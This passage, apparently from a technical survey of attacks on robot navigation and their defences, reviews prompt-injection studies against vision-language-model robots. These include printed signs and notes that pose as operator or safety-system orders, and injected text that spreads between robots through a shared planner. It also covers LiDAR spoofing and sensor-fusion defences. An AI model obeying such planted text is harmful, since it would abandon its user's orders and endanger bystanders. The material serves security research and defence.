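PINA succeeded in 75% of cases on NavGPT, with either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as the language model. The best of four simpler attacks succeeded in 50%. The drone program never failed without an attack, so the researchers counted any deviation as a failure. By that measure, PINA succeeded in 100% of cases on the drone program, and the simpler attacks succeeded in between 62.5% and 84.6%.

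NavGPT navigated poorly even without an attack. With GPT-3.5, its navigation error rose only from 8.49 to 8.76 under attack, while a score combining success with route efficiency fell from 14.30 to 3.56. Liu and colleagues do not state how many tasks they tested. The indoor success rates in the main comparison fit a sample of only 16, but two rates from a further test of PINA on NavGPT, 69.25% and 72.90%, do not, so the number remains unclear.

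### Printed instructions

CHAI (command hijacking against embodied AI) is an attack that places misleading text in the robot's surroundings. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), a generative model first searches for wording that the robot is likely to follow, and the attacker then optimises the text's position, colour and size. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues tested the attack on programs for emergency drone landing, driving and aerial object tracking, and on a real robotic vehicle. They report that it consistently outperformed earlier attacks.

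Chang and colleagues object that CHAI mainly tests perception. The model is asked which action a vehicle should take, but it isn't given a user's order that conflicts with the sign. A successful attack therefore shows that text can determine the model's answer, but not that it can override an order.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who knows the system's name but not the user's request in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*. They generated 100 candidate texts, selected the one another model could read most reliably, and placed it where a third model's attention was strongest. In simulation, they tested ten models on question answering, task planning and navigation, using more than 100 user requests. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time for most combinations of model and task, but Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the text in only 16% to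 35% of cases.

The next experiment used a real ground vehicle that sent its camera images to a server, where a vision-language model chose among six actions. Success on navigation tasks ranged from 80% to 98% across six models. The paper counts an attack as successful if a chosen word appears in the model's answer. It does not report the number of physical trials or how far the vehicle strayed from its route.

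The attack worked less well from farther away and from wider angles. With GPT-4o, its success rate fell from 93% at 1 metre to 36% at 5 metres, and from 90% when the camera viewed the text from 20 degrees to the side to 12% at 60 degrees. The paper calls the attack highly robust to changes of viewpoint, which is hard to reconcile with success rates of 3% to 31% across the six models at 60 degrees. However, a robot driving towards a sign will usually get a better view of it, and one wrong answer may be enough for the attack to work.

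In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026), Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues used a larger sample and a clearer control. They photographed printed notes on a table beside a robot arm and asked three models to plan a sorting task, but the arm never moved. Across 5,670 trials, including controls, attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless greeting in the same spot never changed the result.

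Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, but notes written as if by an operator, a safety system or the robot's own software succeeded in 57% to 80% of cases with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the operator's command. More detailed commands did not always help the robot resist the notes. Notes that replaced the sorting rule worked only when the command stated one, perhaps because there was otherwise nothing to replace.

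In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's written reasoning mentioned the note, so the models had processed the text and given it priority over the command. When Qwen didn't follow a note, its reasoning usually didn't mention it, so Qwen's low attack success rate may rise if the text is more prominent.

### One note, several robots

Injected text can pass from one robot to another through a shared planner. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) reports 252 simulations in which GPT-4o-mini controlled robots doing kitchen tasks. The simulations inserted the text directly into the robots' observations, so they did not test whether a robot could read it through a camera.

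The system sent every robot's observations to the model in one request, and the model chose an action for each robot in order. When the researchers inserted a false hazard warning into the first robot's observations, the second robot carried out at least one harmful action, such as breaking a mug, in all five runs. The first robot never carried out a harmful action when the warning was in the second robot's observations. The researchers attribute this difference to the order in which the request listed the observations and the model gave its answers.

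They then gave each robot its own request. The second robot took the harmful action in none of five runs, compared with three of five in a new set of runs with a shared request. These samples are very small. Even if the true rate of harmful actions with separate requests were 45%, five runs without one would occur about one time in twenty. A different text, which presented the harmful action as a way to protect the robot's own task, got past the separation through the robots' shared memory in one of five runs.

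The studies differ widely in what they tested.

| Study | Task | Trials | Did a real robot move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Finding objects in homes | 100 per object according to the paper, probably fewer | No, simulation |
| Liu and colleagues (PINA) | Following directions, steering a drone | Not stated | No trial reported |
| Burbano and colleagues (CHAI) | Landing, driving, tracking | Four systems | Tests included a real vehicle |
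| Ling and colleagues | Answering, planning, navigating | Over 100 requests in simulation; physical trials not stated | Yes, but success measured in the answer |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Sorting food | 5,670 | No, photographs only |
| Nagaraja and colleagues | Kitchen tasks | 252 | No, simulation |

All the language models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. The rates may not hold for current models, in either direction.

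### Which signs should a robot obey?

Samarakoon and colleagues stopped every attack by painting over all the text in the image before the model received it. Their sorting task didn't require reading labels, so this did no harm there. But a delivery robot that can't read would also ignore "wet paint" and "road closed" signs, and might not find the right office.

Chang and colleagues call this problem trust-boundary confusion. In ordinary software, a trust boundary separates commands from outside data. Signs don't fit this division, because some signs should override the user's order. A robot is unsafe if it ignores all signs or follows all of them.

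They define text as helpful if following it leads to a plan that meets the safety rules, even if the plan overrides the user's order. Text is misleading if it makes the plan depart from that order or break a safety rule. Taken literally, these definitions overlap. Obeying a genuine "road closed" sign meets the safety rules but departs from an order to drive ahead, so the sign is both helpful and misleading. A forged sign can also be both, since stopping may not break any safety rule.

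They tested seven models on 250 image-editing cases and 100 household cases, with both kinds of text. An attack counted as successful if the resulting plan was closer to the injected goal than to the user's. Their remedy divides the work into three calls to the model:

1. An observer lists all the text and symbols in the image.
2. A judge compares this list with the user's order and a set of safety rules, and classifies the text as helpful or misleading.
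3. A planner follows the sign if the judge called it helpful, and otherwise follows only the user.

The table shows how often each model followed the text.

| Model | Misleading, before | Helpful, before | Misleading, with remedy | Helpful, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
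| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

Before the remedy was applied, the main failure was ignoring useful text. GPT-5 never followed a misleading instruction here, but it missed over 96% of the helpful ones, even though it had read such text well in a separate test. The paper claims that most models followed misleading text more readily than helpful text. In this table, that is true only of Claude, so the claim may be based on the household cases.

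Both extra steps, the observer and the judge, are necessary. With only the observer, Gemini followed misleading text in 36.0% of cases, up from 5.5%, because the text now reached the planner unfiltered. With only the judge, Gemini followed almost no text, misleading or not.

The remedy is much weaker against calculated pixel noise. When the attacker had full access to Qwen, 34% to 56% of misleading attacks still succeeded. Compressing the image as a JPEG reduced the success rate to between 3% and 8%, so a robot might need both measures. Three calls also take longer than one, which matters for a moving vehicle.

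Chang and colleagues also demonstrated the remedy on a real robot arm. A user told the arm to box a toy with a handwritten wet-paint warning beside it. GPT-4o planned the move anyway without the remedy, but the system raised an alert when the remedy was added. In edited street photographs, the remedy made the vehicle stop for a "road closed" sign and ignore a direction on a billboard. In another test, a drone's model chose a roof with people on it because of text that falsely described it as safe. The remedy rejected the text because the people were visible. These are single illustrated cases, so they give no success rate.

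The judge could check the false assurance against the rest of the image. It often can't check a prohibition this way, because a corridor may look clear even when there is a good reason to close it. A well-made forgery would look the same to the judge as a genuine sign. A partial answer is to let signs make the robot more cautious but never less. A forged sign could then delay or block the robot, as a crate could, but could not lead it into a dangerous place. This rule needs exceptions, because stopping in the middle of a road is dangerous.

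### Compared with crates, mirrors and lasers

The table compares these attacks with those on planning and localisation. Its entries are rough judgements based on the experiments.

| Attack | Cost | Required knowledge | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate in a corridor | Almost nothing | The route | Any robot that has to pass that spot |
| Moving mirror | Low | The route and a good position | LiDAR-steered robots within a few metres |
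| Laser spoofing | Moderate | The route and the type of LiDAR, sometimes its scan pattern | Robots with that LiDAR, within range of the beam |
| Adversarial patch | Low to print, more to design | A copy of the network and a model of the scene | Mainly robots with the same network |
| Printed instruction | Almost nothing | That a language model reads the scene; its name helps | Robots with a susceptible model, within a few metres |
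| Text inserted into the input | Low once the attacker has access | A way in, and a similar system for testing | Every robot that receives the input |

A printed instruction is as cheap as a crate but, unlike a crate, can replace the robot's task. It can also work on models from different makers. One note written as an operator's order succeeded in an average of 80% of cases across the three models that Samarakoon and colleagues tested. An attacker could put up many copies without calculating a separate position for each robot.

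How much an attacker's sign can affect the robot depends on how much of the robot the language model controls. If the model only sets the destination, a sign could send the robot to the wrong office, but the ordinary planner would still steer it around the furniture. If the model controls each movement, a sign could affect every turn, and only a separate safety stop could keep a wrong answer from causing a collision.

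## Why does a correct algorithm not make a secure robot?

No proof guarantees that a language model will choose the right action. A* does have a proof, as do some methods of localisation and obstacle avoidance, yet attackers can mislead the robots that use them too. An algorithm is correct if it meets its specification whenever its assumptions hold. A robot is secure in operation if it keeps doing its job safely while someone tries to prevent it. Correctness is therefore a conditional statement:

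if the assumptions hold, then the property holds.

A correctness proof guarantees a property of an algorithm only when the proof's assumptions hold. An attacker can remove that guarantee by making one assumption false, without finding a mistake in the proof.

### What the guarantees assume

A* is guaranteed to find a lowest-cost path, if one exists, when the grid is finite, no costs are negative and the heuristic is admissible. A crate in the corridor or a false obstacle in the costmap doesn't affect these conditions, but it breaks the separate assumption that the grid matches the building and will keep matching it until the robot arrives. Szvoren and colleagues similarly conclude that the robustness of A* depends on the robot's surroundings as well as the algorithm's design.

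Probabilistic localisation relies on an assumption about the surroundings from the start. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (2011), in *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments*, set out the rule that AMCL applies to its collection of guesses. After each scan s, the software updates its belief in every possible position l:

new belief in l = α · P(s | l) · old belief in l.

P(s | l) is the probability of getting that scan at l, and α scales the beliefs so that they add up to 1. The rule depends on the Markov assumption that the robot's position is the only thing in its surroundings that systematically affects its readings. The belief converges on the true position as scans accumulate if this assumption holds, the sensor model is accurate, and places look different enough.

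Suppose an attacker puts up a panel that makes each scan twice as probable at a wrong position as at the true one. If the two positions start out equally likely, then after ten scans the robot's belief has converged on the wrong one, with odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. That confidence would be justified if the scans were independent, but the same panel distorted all ten, so together they provide little more evidence than one.

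Ordinary passers-by break the Markov assumption too. Fox and colleagues dealt with this by updating the robot's belief about its position only with measurements that probably came from objects on the map. Their robots guided visitors through crowded museums in Bonn and Washington. The method works because people standing around a robot rarely resemble the mapped walls. A false wall close to where the map has a real one would be more likely to pass this filter.

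Some researchers try to state such conditions exactly. *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (2022) derives conditions on the good data under which an estimate is guaranteed to be close to the truth. When bad data far outnumber good data, a sound algorithm has to return several estimates and can guarantee only that at least one is close. A robot would then need other information to choose among them.

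The overall share of bad data can also be misleading. In the earlier corridor example, the 10 false points made up less than 5% of the scan, but they were half of the points that measured forward motion.

### A proof that a robot will not collide

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a theorem prover called KeYmaera to check the dynamic window approach. Their model includes the robot's physical motion as well as its control decisions. The theorems have the form

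initial condition → [controller and motion] safety.

This means that if the robot starts in a state that meets the initial condition, every possible run of the model is safe. In the version called passive safety, the robot never touches an obstacle while it is moving. It may accelerate only if its distance to the nearest obstacle is greater than

v²/2b + V·v/b + (A/b + 1) · (A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V)).

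Here v is the robot's speed, A its maximum acceleration, b the braking it can count on, ε the longest time between control decisions and V the highest speed of any obstacle. The first term is the robot's braking distance. The second is how far an obstacle could approach while the robot brakes, and the rest allows for the delay before the robot reacts.

For a robot moving at 1 metre per second, with A = b = 1 metre per second squared, ε = 0.05 seconds and V = 1 metre per second, the required distance is 1.70 metres. If someone pushes a trolley towards it at 2 metres per second, the assumption about V is false. A robot that starts to brake at 1.70 metres would hit the trolley 0.63 seconds later, while still moving at 0.37 metres per second.

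Mitsch and colleagues also proved versions that allow for imperfect sensors and brakes, each with its own bound. The last column below lists possible ways to break each assumption. These ways are not from their paper.

| Bound | What it limits | How someone might exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| V | Speed of obstacles | Running or pushing a trolley at the robot |
| ε | Time between control decisions | Overloading the robot's computer |
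| b and Δa | Loss of braking power | Making the floor slippery |
| Δp | Error in the robot's estimated position | Using a moving mirror or false satellite signals |
| Δv | Error in the robot's measured speed | Sending false odometry messages |

They left the problem of errors in the measured distance to an obstacle for future work, though they expected it to be easier to handle than errors in the robot's position. A bound on distance errors would help with a noisy sensor, but not with dark cloth, because a LiDAR may get no reading from it.

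A builder could choose wider bounds to cover attackers as well, but this slows the robot down. The table below gives the highest speed, rounded down, at which the robot described above may still accelerate. The nearest obstacle is 1.25 metres away in the corridor and 0.25 metres away in the doorway. The first two rows match figures in the paper, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Highest obstacle speed allowed for | In the corridor | In the doorway |
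|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 1.48 m/s | 0.61 m/s |
| 1 m/s | 0.77 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| 2 m/s | 0.45 m/s | 0.02 m/s |
| 5 m/s, a running person | 0.14 m/s | Cannot move |

Position errors are even harder to allow for, because Δp adds directly to the required distance. The MirrorDrift attack caused errors of more than 3 metres outdoors, and few corridors are wide enough for a robot to stay that far from the walls.

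Mitsch and colleagues also describe a monitor that compares successive measurements with the model while the robot runs. If a change is inconsistent with the model, for example because an obstacle is moving faster than V, the robot takes a fail-safe action such as stopping. But the monitor would accept false measurements that are consistent with the model, such as a false wall that approaches at walking pace.

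### Random faults and deliberate ones

Engineers often give a robot two sensors so that one can make up for a fault in the other. Suppose each sensor fails on 1 trip in 10,000. If the faults are independent, both fail on the same trip once in 100 million trips. For a robot that makes 20 trips a day, that is about once in 13,700 years.

The general formula is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

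If two sensors fail independently, the second has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing when the first does, but an attacker who disables both at once makes that a certainty. If such an attacker appears on only 1 trip in 10,000, both sensors fail about once every 500 days. Fog or a power cut can also affect both sensors together, so engineers already look for common causes in ordinary safety work. An attacker looks for them too, and chooses when and where the failure happens. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of making a driverless car brake suddenly on a motorway ramp or block the road outside a fire station.

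A robot can also fail despite high average test scores. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) built inputs that scored very well on measures of perception quality but still made driving planners fail. They did this for two planners in a simulator, without using knowledge of how the planners worked inside.

These failures were isolated among the possible inputs, so random testing would probably miss them. If one input in a billion causes a failure, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding one. Sadeghi and colleagues instead used a boundary attack, a search that typically starts from an input that causes a failure and moves it step by step towards a normal one, checking that the failure persists. Isolation also makes attacks harder outside a simulator, because an attacker using real objects may not be able to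 produce exactly the right error.

Safety standards often treat accidents and attacks separately. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise because a system's specification or performance is inadequate, even if no part has broken. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse. It applies to road vehicles in series production, so it wouldn't cover the delivery robot in its office building.

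A shop's mirror that confuses a passing car's LiDAR would fall within this scope, since the sensor performs inadequately near mirrors. It is less clear whether the standard covers an attacker who swings the same mirror. The attacker hasn't broken into a computer and isn't using the car, so neither exclusion fits well. Even if the standard applies, a risk estimate based on how often mirrors happen to stand beside roads would understate the risk from someone who brings one on purpose. ISO lists the standard as due for revision.

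### Safe robots that anyone can stop

A robot that never moves satisfies passive safety but is useless. Availability, meaning that the robot does its job when people need it, requires separate proofs. Mitsch and colleagues proved that a robot can get across a junction, but they had to assume that the other vehicle keeps moving at some minimum speed, because one that stopped in the junction could block it forever. They also point out that an unrestricted obstacle could move into each new path the robot chooses. Carolyn Marvin did much the same to delivery robots in Philadelphia. The safety proof assumes a limit on how fast others can move, and the proof of progress must also assume that they get out of the way.

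Wan and colleagues looked for places where driverless cars are too cautious. They expected such flaws to be common because a single fatal crash can badly damage a company, so makers have a strong reason to prefer stopping. Their testing program, PlanFuzz, generated traffic scenes with objects that, under normal driving rules, shouldn't make a car give up. It found nine flaws in three planners from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop.

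One of the flaws in Apollo lets an attacker use a safety margin to stop the car. The planner leaves 0.4 metres clear beside each obstacle and treats the lane as blocked if the remaining width is less than the car's 2.11 metres. Suppose someone puts cardboard boxes 10 centimetres outside both edges of a 2.7-metre lane. The gap between the boxes is 2.9 metres, so after subtracting the two margins the planner has 2.1 metres left and stops the car. The car could have passed with almost 40 centimetres to spare on each side. A smaller margin would prevent this stop but would also let the car pass closer to a pedestrian.

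Stopping isn't always harmless. Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. Remote staff tried to help twice and made things worse, and other drivers had to use the oncoming lane to get past. The researchers suspected that the planner was at fault but could not confirm it.

### The freezing robot problem

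Robots also stop for people who aren't trying to block them. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which a planner in a dense crowd finds every forward path unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) points out that a usable path typically exists.

Suppose two people walk towards the delivery robot in a corridor 3 metres wide. Each is half a metre wide, and the software allows for a sideways drift of 0.3 metres per second in either direction. After three seconds, the strip it predicts each person could occupy is 2.3 metres wide. If they walk about a metre apart near the middle of the corridor, the two strips cover its whole width, and the planner can't find a free path.

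Trautman and Krause argue that better predictions wouldn't solve the problem, because neither the individual predictions nor their uncertainty has much to do with it. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes the problem partly to growing uncertainty, but also concludes that perfect predictions of each person's path wouldn't be enough. A row of people walking side by side may leave no gap until the robot comes closer and they make room for it, so a planner that treats their paths as fixed never finds the gap.

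*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) therefore models people and the robot as cooperating to avoid one another. This helps when people are willing to make room, but someone who wants to hold up the robot won't move, so the robot has to stop closer to that person or risk a collision. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) instead predicts where the robot might freeze and steers it around that area. The paper reports more than 80% less freezing in challenging indoor scenarios, but only with ordinary pedestrians. A person who follows the robot could keep creating new places for it to freeze.

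### The objection that people get stuck too

A crate in a corridor delays people as well as robots, so it would be unfair to call the robot's planner defective for the unavoidable part of the delay. In the earlier example, anyone who has to take the back route instead of the corridor walks 15 metres farther, however well they plan. A person who can't see the crate until the last moment also has to turn back. In their tests, Wan and colleagues likewise don't treat an obstacle placed directly in front of the car as evidence of a flaw in the planner.

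The objection is weaker when the attacker relies on the robot's predictability. A* returns the same route every time if the map, start, goal and tie-breaking rule stay the same. Szvoren and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that an attacker knows the map and the goal, because robots work in the same places repeatedly. People have habits too, but someone who meets a crate in the corridor on Monday and Tuesday may well take the back route on Wednesday. A robot that plans each trip from the original map will enter the corridor again, so a thief would know where to wait for it, even if the delay is small.

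An attack does more damage when many identical robots encounter it. If 20 delivery robots make the trip one after another and each has to discover the crate for itself, each loses 45 seconds, or 15 minutes in total. If the first robot reports the crate, each of the others loses only the 15 seconds for the detour, and the total falls to five and a half minutes. A software flaw can also affect a whole fleet, whereas people faced with boxes beside a lane would not all stop. Wan and colleagues found the Apollo flaw in version 5.0 and confirmed that it was still there in version 6.0.

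The objection fails completely for false obstacles. When Szvoren and colleagues added an obstacle to the costmap, a person could have walked straight through it. The comparison with people therefore suggests measuring how much longer the robot takes than a sensible person with the same view of the corridor. If a real crate is hidden behind a corner, the robot may take no longer than the person. If the obstacle is false, the whole delay counts against the robot, even though A* has made no mistake. The weakness is in the system that let someone else write to its map, though whether that is a legal defect is a separate question.

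## Which defences work, and against whom?

A robot can detect a false obstacle in its costmap if its software compares the costmap with something the attacker can't change. Most of the defences researchers have tested rely on such comparisons, so they protect against an attacker who can falsify one source of information but not the others.

### Checking the LiDAR against the wheels

A laser at the roadside can add false points to a scan, but it can't turn the robot's wheels. ISD-SLAM, the defence that Nagata and colleagues published together with the D-SLAMSpoof attack, makes use of this. It estimates the robot's motion once from LiDAR scans and once from inertial sensors or wheel odometry, and calculates

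D = w₁ · E_direction + w₂ · E_speed.

The two errors measure how much the estimates differ in direction and speed of travel, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. If D exceeds a threshold, the software discards the LiDAR estimate and continues with the inertial one. When the attack ends, the software restarts SLAM and joins the new path to the old one. This defence needs no extra hardware, whereas an earlier one needed raw signals that most commercial LiDARs don't provide.

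D-SLAMSpoof and MirrorDrift also worked against some SLAM programs that already use inertial data, such as FAST-LIO2. These programs combine LiDAR and inertial data into one estimate, which strong false evidence from the LiDAR can still distort. ISD-SLAM keeps a separate inertial estimate for comparison.

In simulated attacks on FAST-LIO2, ISD-SLAM detected 97% of the spoofing errors, and 4% of its alarms were false. The paper's introduction and conclusion describe this as "over 90% accuracy". The researchers tuned ISD-SLAM on one course and tested it on others. Their real-world trial tested only the attack.

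The precision would be much lower where attacks are rare. If half of the test consisted of attacks, a precision of 0.96 means that the alarm sounded in about 4% of the moments without an attack. At that rate, about 98% of the alarms would be false for a delivery robot that is under attack for one minute in a thousand. False alarms do little harm if the robot only switches to its wheels for a few seconds, but they would be intolerable if every alarm stopped the robot or called a person.

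ISD-SLAM prevents sudden jumps in the robot's estimated position, but the estimate still drifts slowly. In the test by Macenski and colleagues, position estimates from wheels and inertial sensors were 2.81 and 4.25 metres off after 541 metres of travel. If these errors grew evenly with distance, the delivery robot would use up its 0.2 metres of clearance at a doorway after 25 to 40 metres. The published version of ISD-SLAM also assumes that the vehicle moved at a constant velocity between the alarm and the restart, which is wrong for a robot that turns a corner or stops for someone.

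A patient attacker could probably stay below the threshold. In the earlier corridor example, 10 false points had as much influence as the 10 real points on the end wall. The real wall comes 0.1 metres closer with each scan. If the false wall comes 0.11 metres closer, the error in the estimated position grows by 0.005 metres per scan, or 0.05 metres per second. That is a speed error of 5%, which a detector would have to tolerate if the wheels sometimes slip that much. After 20 seconds the robot's estimated position is a metre too far forward.

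Comparing total distances would catch this. Over those 20 seconds, the distance is 21 metres by the LiDAR estimate and 20 by the wheels. If the wheels are accurate to 1%, their error accounts for only 0.2 metres of the 1-metre difference. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to keep the error close to the wheels' normal drift, which is a much tighter limit. Nagata and colleagues tested neither a slow attack designed to avoid their detector nor a check on total distance. They say the weights are hard to choose when the route is unknown in advance.

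They also recommend LiDARs that randomise their pulses, although these don't stop attacks that use a mirror. ISD-SLAM might detect a moving mirror, because wheel odometry would still measure the robot's true motion, but nobody has reported testing this. Neither measure helps against an attacker who can also send false odometry messages.

### How many sensors are enough?

Suppose satellite positioning puts an outdoor delivery robot 10 metres from a gate, while LiDAR localisation puts it 14 metres away. At least one reading is wrong, but the robot can't tell which. If a third, independent reading also gives 14 metres and the attacker can falsify only one sensor, the satellite position must be the false one.

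Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved a general version of this rule. They describe a robot or other machine by

x(t+1) = A x(t),  y(t) = C x(t) + e(t).

Here x is the true state, such as position and speed, and y contains the sensor readings. A describes how the state changes, C describes what each sensor measures, and e is whatever the attacker adds. The attacker may add values of any size, but only to the same q sensors throughout. The software can recover the true state if and only if any two different states would give different readings on more than 2q sensors at some point during the measurements.

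Otherwise, an attacker could make two states look identical. Suppose only 2q sensors give different readings at 10 metres and at 14 metres. The attacker can make q of them show 14 when the robot is at 10 metres, or make the other q show 10 when it is at 14 metres. The readings are the same in both cases, so no program could tell the states apart.

*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives the condition in another form. A system is observable if its readings over time are enough to work out its state. To correct q false sensors exactly, it must stay observable after any 2q sensors are removed. Correcting one false position sensor therefore takes at least three sensors, because one must remain to give the position after two are removed. Correcting two takes at least five. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014)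 points out that correction is impossible once an attacker controls half of the sensors or more.

A robot needs fewer sensors to detect an attack than to correct it. *Linear system security* (2017) defines a security index, the smallest number of sensors an attacker must falsify to go unnoticed. Falsifying half that number, rounded up, is enough to prevent correction. In the paper's example, a system with seven sensors has an index of 5, so an attacker must falsify at least five to go unnoticed but only three to leave the software unsure of the true state. For three position readings, the index is 3. If two false readings agree, they still conflict with the true one, so the robot can detect the attack, but a majority vote would choose the wrong position.

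A robot may have fewer independent position readings than it appears to. A wheel encoder measures speed, so it can replace a lost position reading only if the software already knows where the robot started. Two localisation programs that use the same LiDAR count as one source, because a single mirror can corrupt the data both rely on. Even two LiDARs may count as one source if the same mirror is in view of both.

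These theorems also assume noise-free readings, at least in their simplest form. Real sensors never agree exactly, so the software needs a tolerance, and an attacker can hide inside it. Bezzo, Weimer and colleagues (2014), in *Attack Resilient State Estimation for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, dealt with noise by gradually reducing the influence of suspicious sensors instead of excluding them. Their program predicts each reading and adds a penalty d to the sensor's assumed error. At every step, d changes by

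η · [((reading − prediction) / σ)² − 1],

where σ is the expected spread and η sets how fast the program reacts. A reading three spreads from the prediction adds 8η, and a sensor with a large penalty has little influence on the estimate. The penalty can't fall below zero.

Bezzo and colleagues estimated speed from wheel encoders, inertial sensors and GPS, each of which can provide it, and assumed that an attacker controls fewer than half of them. They report extensive outdoor experiments on two ground robots, with attacks that exploited unauthenticated ROS messages. These experiments are stronger evidence than a simulation, but they concern speed, not position. An attacker who always keeps a false reading within one spread of the prediction never raises the penalty in the formula. *Robustness of Attack-Resilient State Estimators* bounds the error that modelling mistakes and timing faults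 can cause, and also includes experiments on a ground vehicle.

### Changing speed when the camera images look wrong

Some robots find their position by visual place recognition. They compare the current camera image with stored images and take the location of the most similar one. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (Malone, Claxton and colleagues, 2025) studies what such a robot could gain from an imperfect attack detector.

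The researchers divided recorded routes through an office and a campus into zones, each with a "safe" speed that the robot didn't know. At the safe speed, each image had a 10% chance of an attack, and at the other speed a 70% chance. They simulated the attack detector rather than using a real one, generating true and false alarms at chosen rates. After ten alarms, the robot tried both speeds for ten images each and continued at the one with fewer alarms. Speed stood for any change that might help, such as switching to another sensor or route.

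A detector that caught 75% of attacks and falsely flagged 25% of normal images reduced the mean position error by 42% to 60%, depending on the place and the recognition program. With the program SALAD in the office, the error fell from 0.60 to 0.25 metres. A poor detector can help this much because the robot only has to compare two speeds, and ten images produce about three alarms on average at the safe speed and six at the other. A detector that was right half the time brought no clear improvement.

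The largest errors hardly changed. In the office, they stayed at about 35 metres with the 75% detector, whichever program the robot used. A single undetected false match can therefore still put the robot's estimate of its position in the wrong part of the building, unless other software rejects the jump. The 75% detector would also raise false alarms on three in ten images at the safe speed, so the robot would reach ten alarms after about 33 images and start testing speeds again.

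The experiment also makes defence easier by making the danger depend on speed. Changing speed would not help against an attacker who can strike equally well at both speeds. The attacks altered the numerical descriptions that the software computes from images, so the results provide little evidence about attacks that use a poster or a light in the robot's view.

The most damaging attacks copied values from the robot's stored reference images, so operators should keep the image database secret as well as protect it from changes. In a separate test, images altered to fool the recognition program MixVPR raised its mean error from 2.86 to 353.5 metres, but raised that of another program, SALAD, only from 1.80 to 2.43 metres. Adding a second program that works differently may therefore help catch an attack designed for the first, even though both use the same camera.

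### Planning for someone who wants the robot to be late

None of these checks helps against a real crate, because the sensors report it correctly, but the planner can still reduce the harm it causes. The examples below use the building described earlier, with a 20-metre corridor, a 35-metre back route and a robot that drives at 1 metre per second.

A robot that varies its route is harder to ambush. Suppose an attacker can leave one crate, either 15 metres along the corridor or 30 metres along the back route, and the robot doesn't discover the crate until it gets there. If the robot always takes the corridor, the attacker blocks it and the trip takes 65 seconds. If the robot chooses its route by tossing a coin, the trip takes 50 seconds on average, whichever route the attacker blocks.

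But the coin toss also raises the average undisturbed trip from 20 to 27.5 seconds. Since it saves 15 seconds on each attacked trip, it reduces the average delay only if someone attacks more than a third of all trips, which would be an extraordinary rate. Varying the route makes more sense against theft, because a thief waiting in the corridor would meet the robot on only half its trips. It also makes more sense where the routes are almost equally long. If the back route measured 21 metres, tossing a coin would add half a second to the average undisturbed trip.

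Detecting a blocked corridor earlier usually works better. A camera that shows the whole corridor from the entrance cuts the delay caused by the crate from 45 seconds to 15, without slowing normal trips. Reports from other robots also give early warning, but a false report could send a whole fleet the long way round. The operator can limit this by making reports expire, so that robots check the corridor again.

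A planner can also choose the route with the shortest worst case. Suppose the building has a third route of 24 metres, which runs 10 metres to a junction where one passage of 14 metres and another of 18 lead to the office. With one crate at the worst spot, a robot that starts down the corridor drives 20 metres in, 20 back and 24 by the third route, a total of 64 metres. A robot that starts on the third route drives at most 56 metres: 10 to the junction, 14 down the shorter passage, 14 back and 18 along the other. Every ordinary trip takes 4 seconds longer. In Nav2, a builder could approximate this by penalising long passages with no side exits. The plan does not limit the delay if the attacker has enough crates to close every route.

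A robot's route can also make false positions easier to detect. In the radio-station example of Liu and colleagues, an attacker who wants to stay hidden can only push the robot sideways, because the station reveals any change from the planned distance. They proved that even a sideways push is impossible if the robot always accelerates at full power straight towards or away from the station, because it has no power left to move sideways. However, such a path can differ greatly from the fastest one, and constant full acceleration would be impractical for work such as delivering parcels. Noisy sensors would also give the attacker more room to hide.

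A more practical idea is to avoid places where false signals do most harm. In SLAMSpoof, Nagata and colleagues used a score to find good positions for an attacker. A planner could use the same score to decide which open stretches to avoid. This use is untested, and it would lengthen some trips.

### Signed and encrypted messages

SROS 2, the set of security features in ROS 2, gives each program a certificate, a private key and a file listing what it may read and send. Programs without valid credentials can't join the protected network, and encryption stops outsiders from reading the network's messages.

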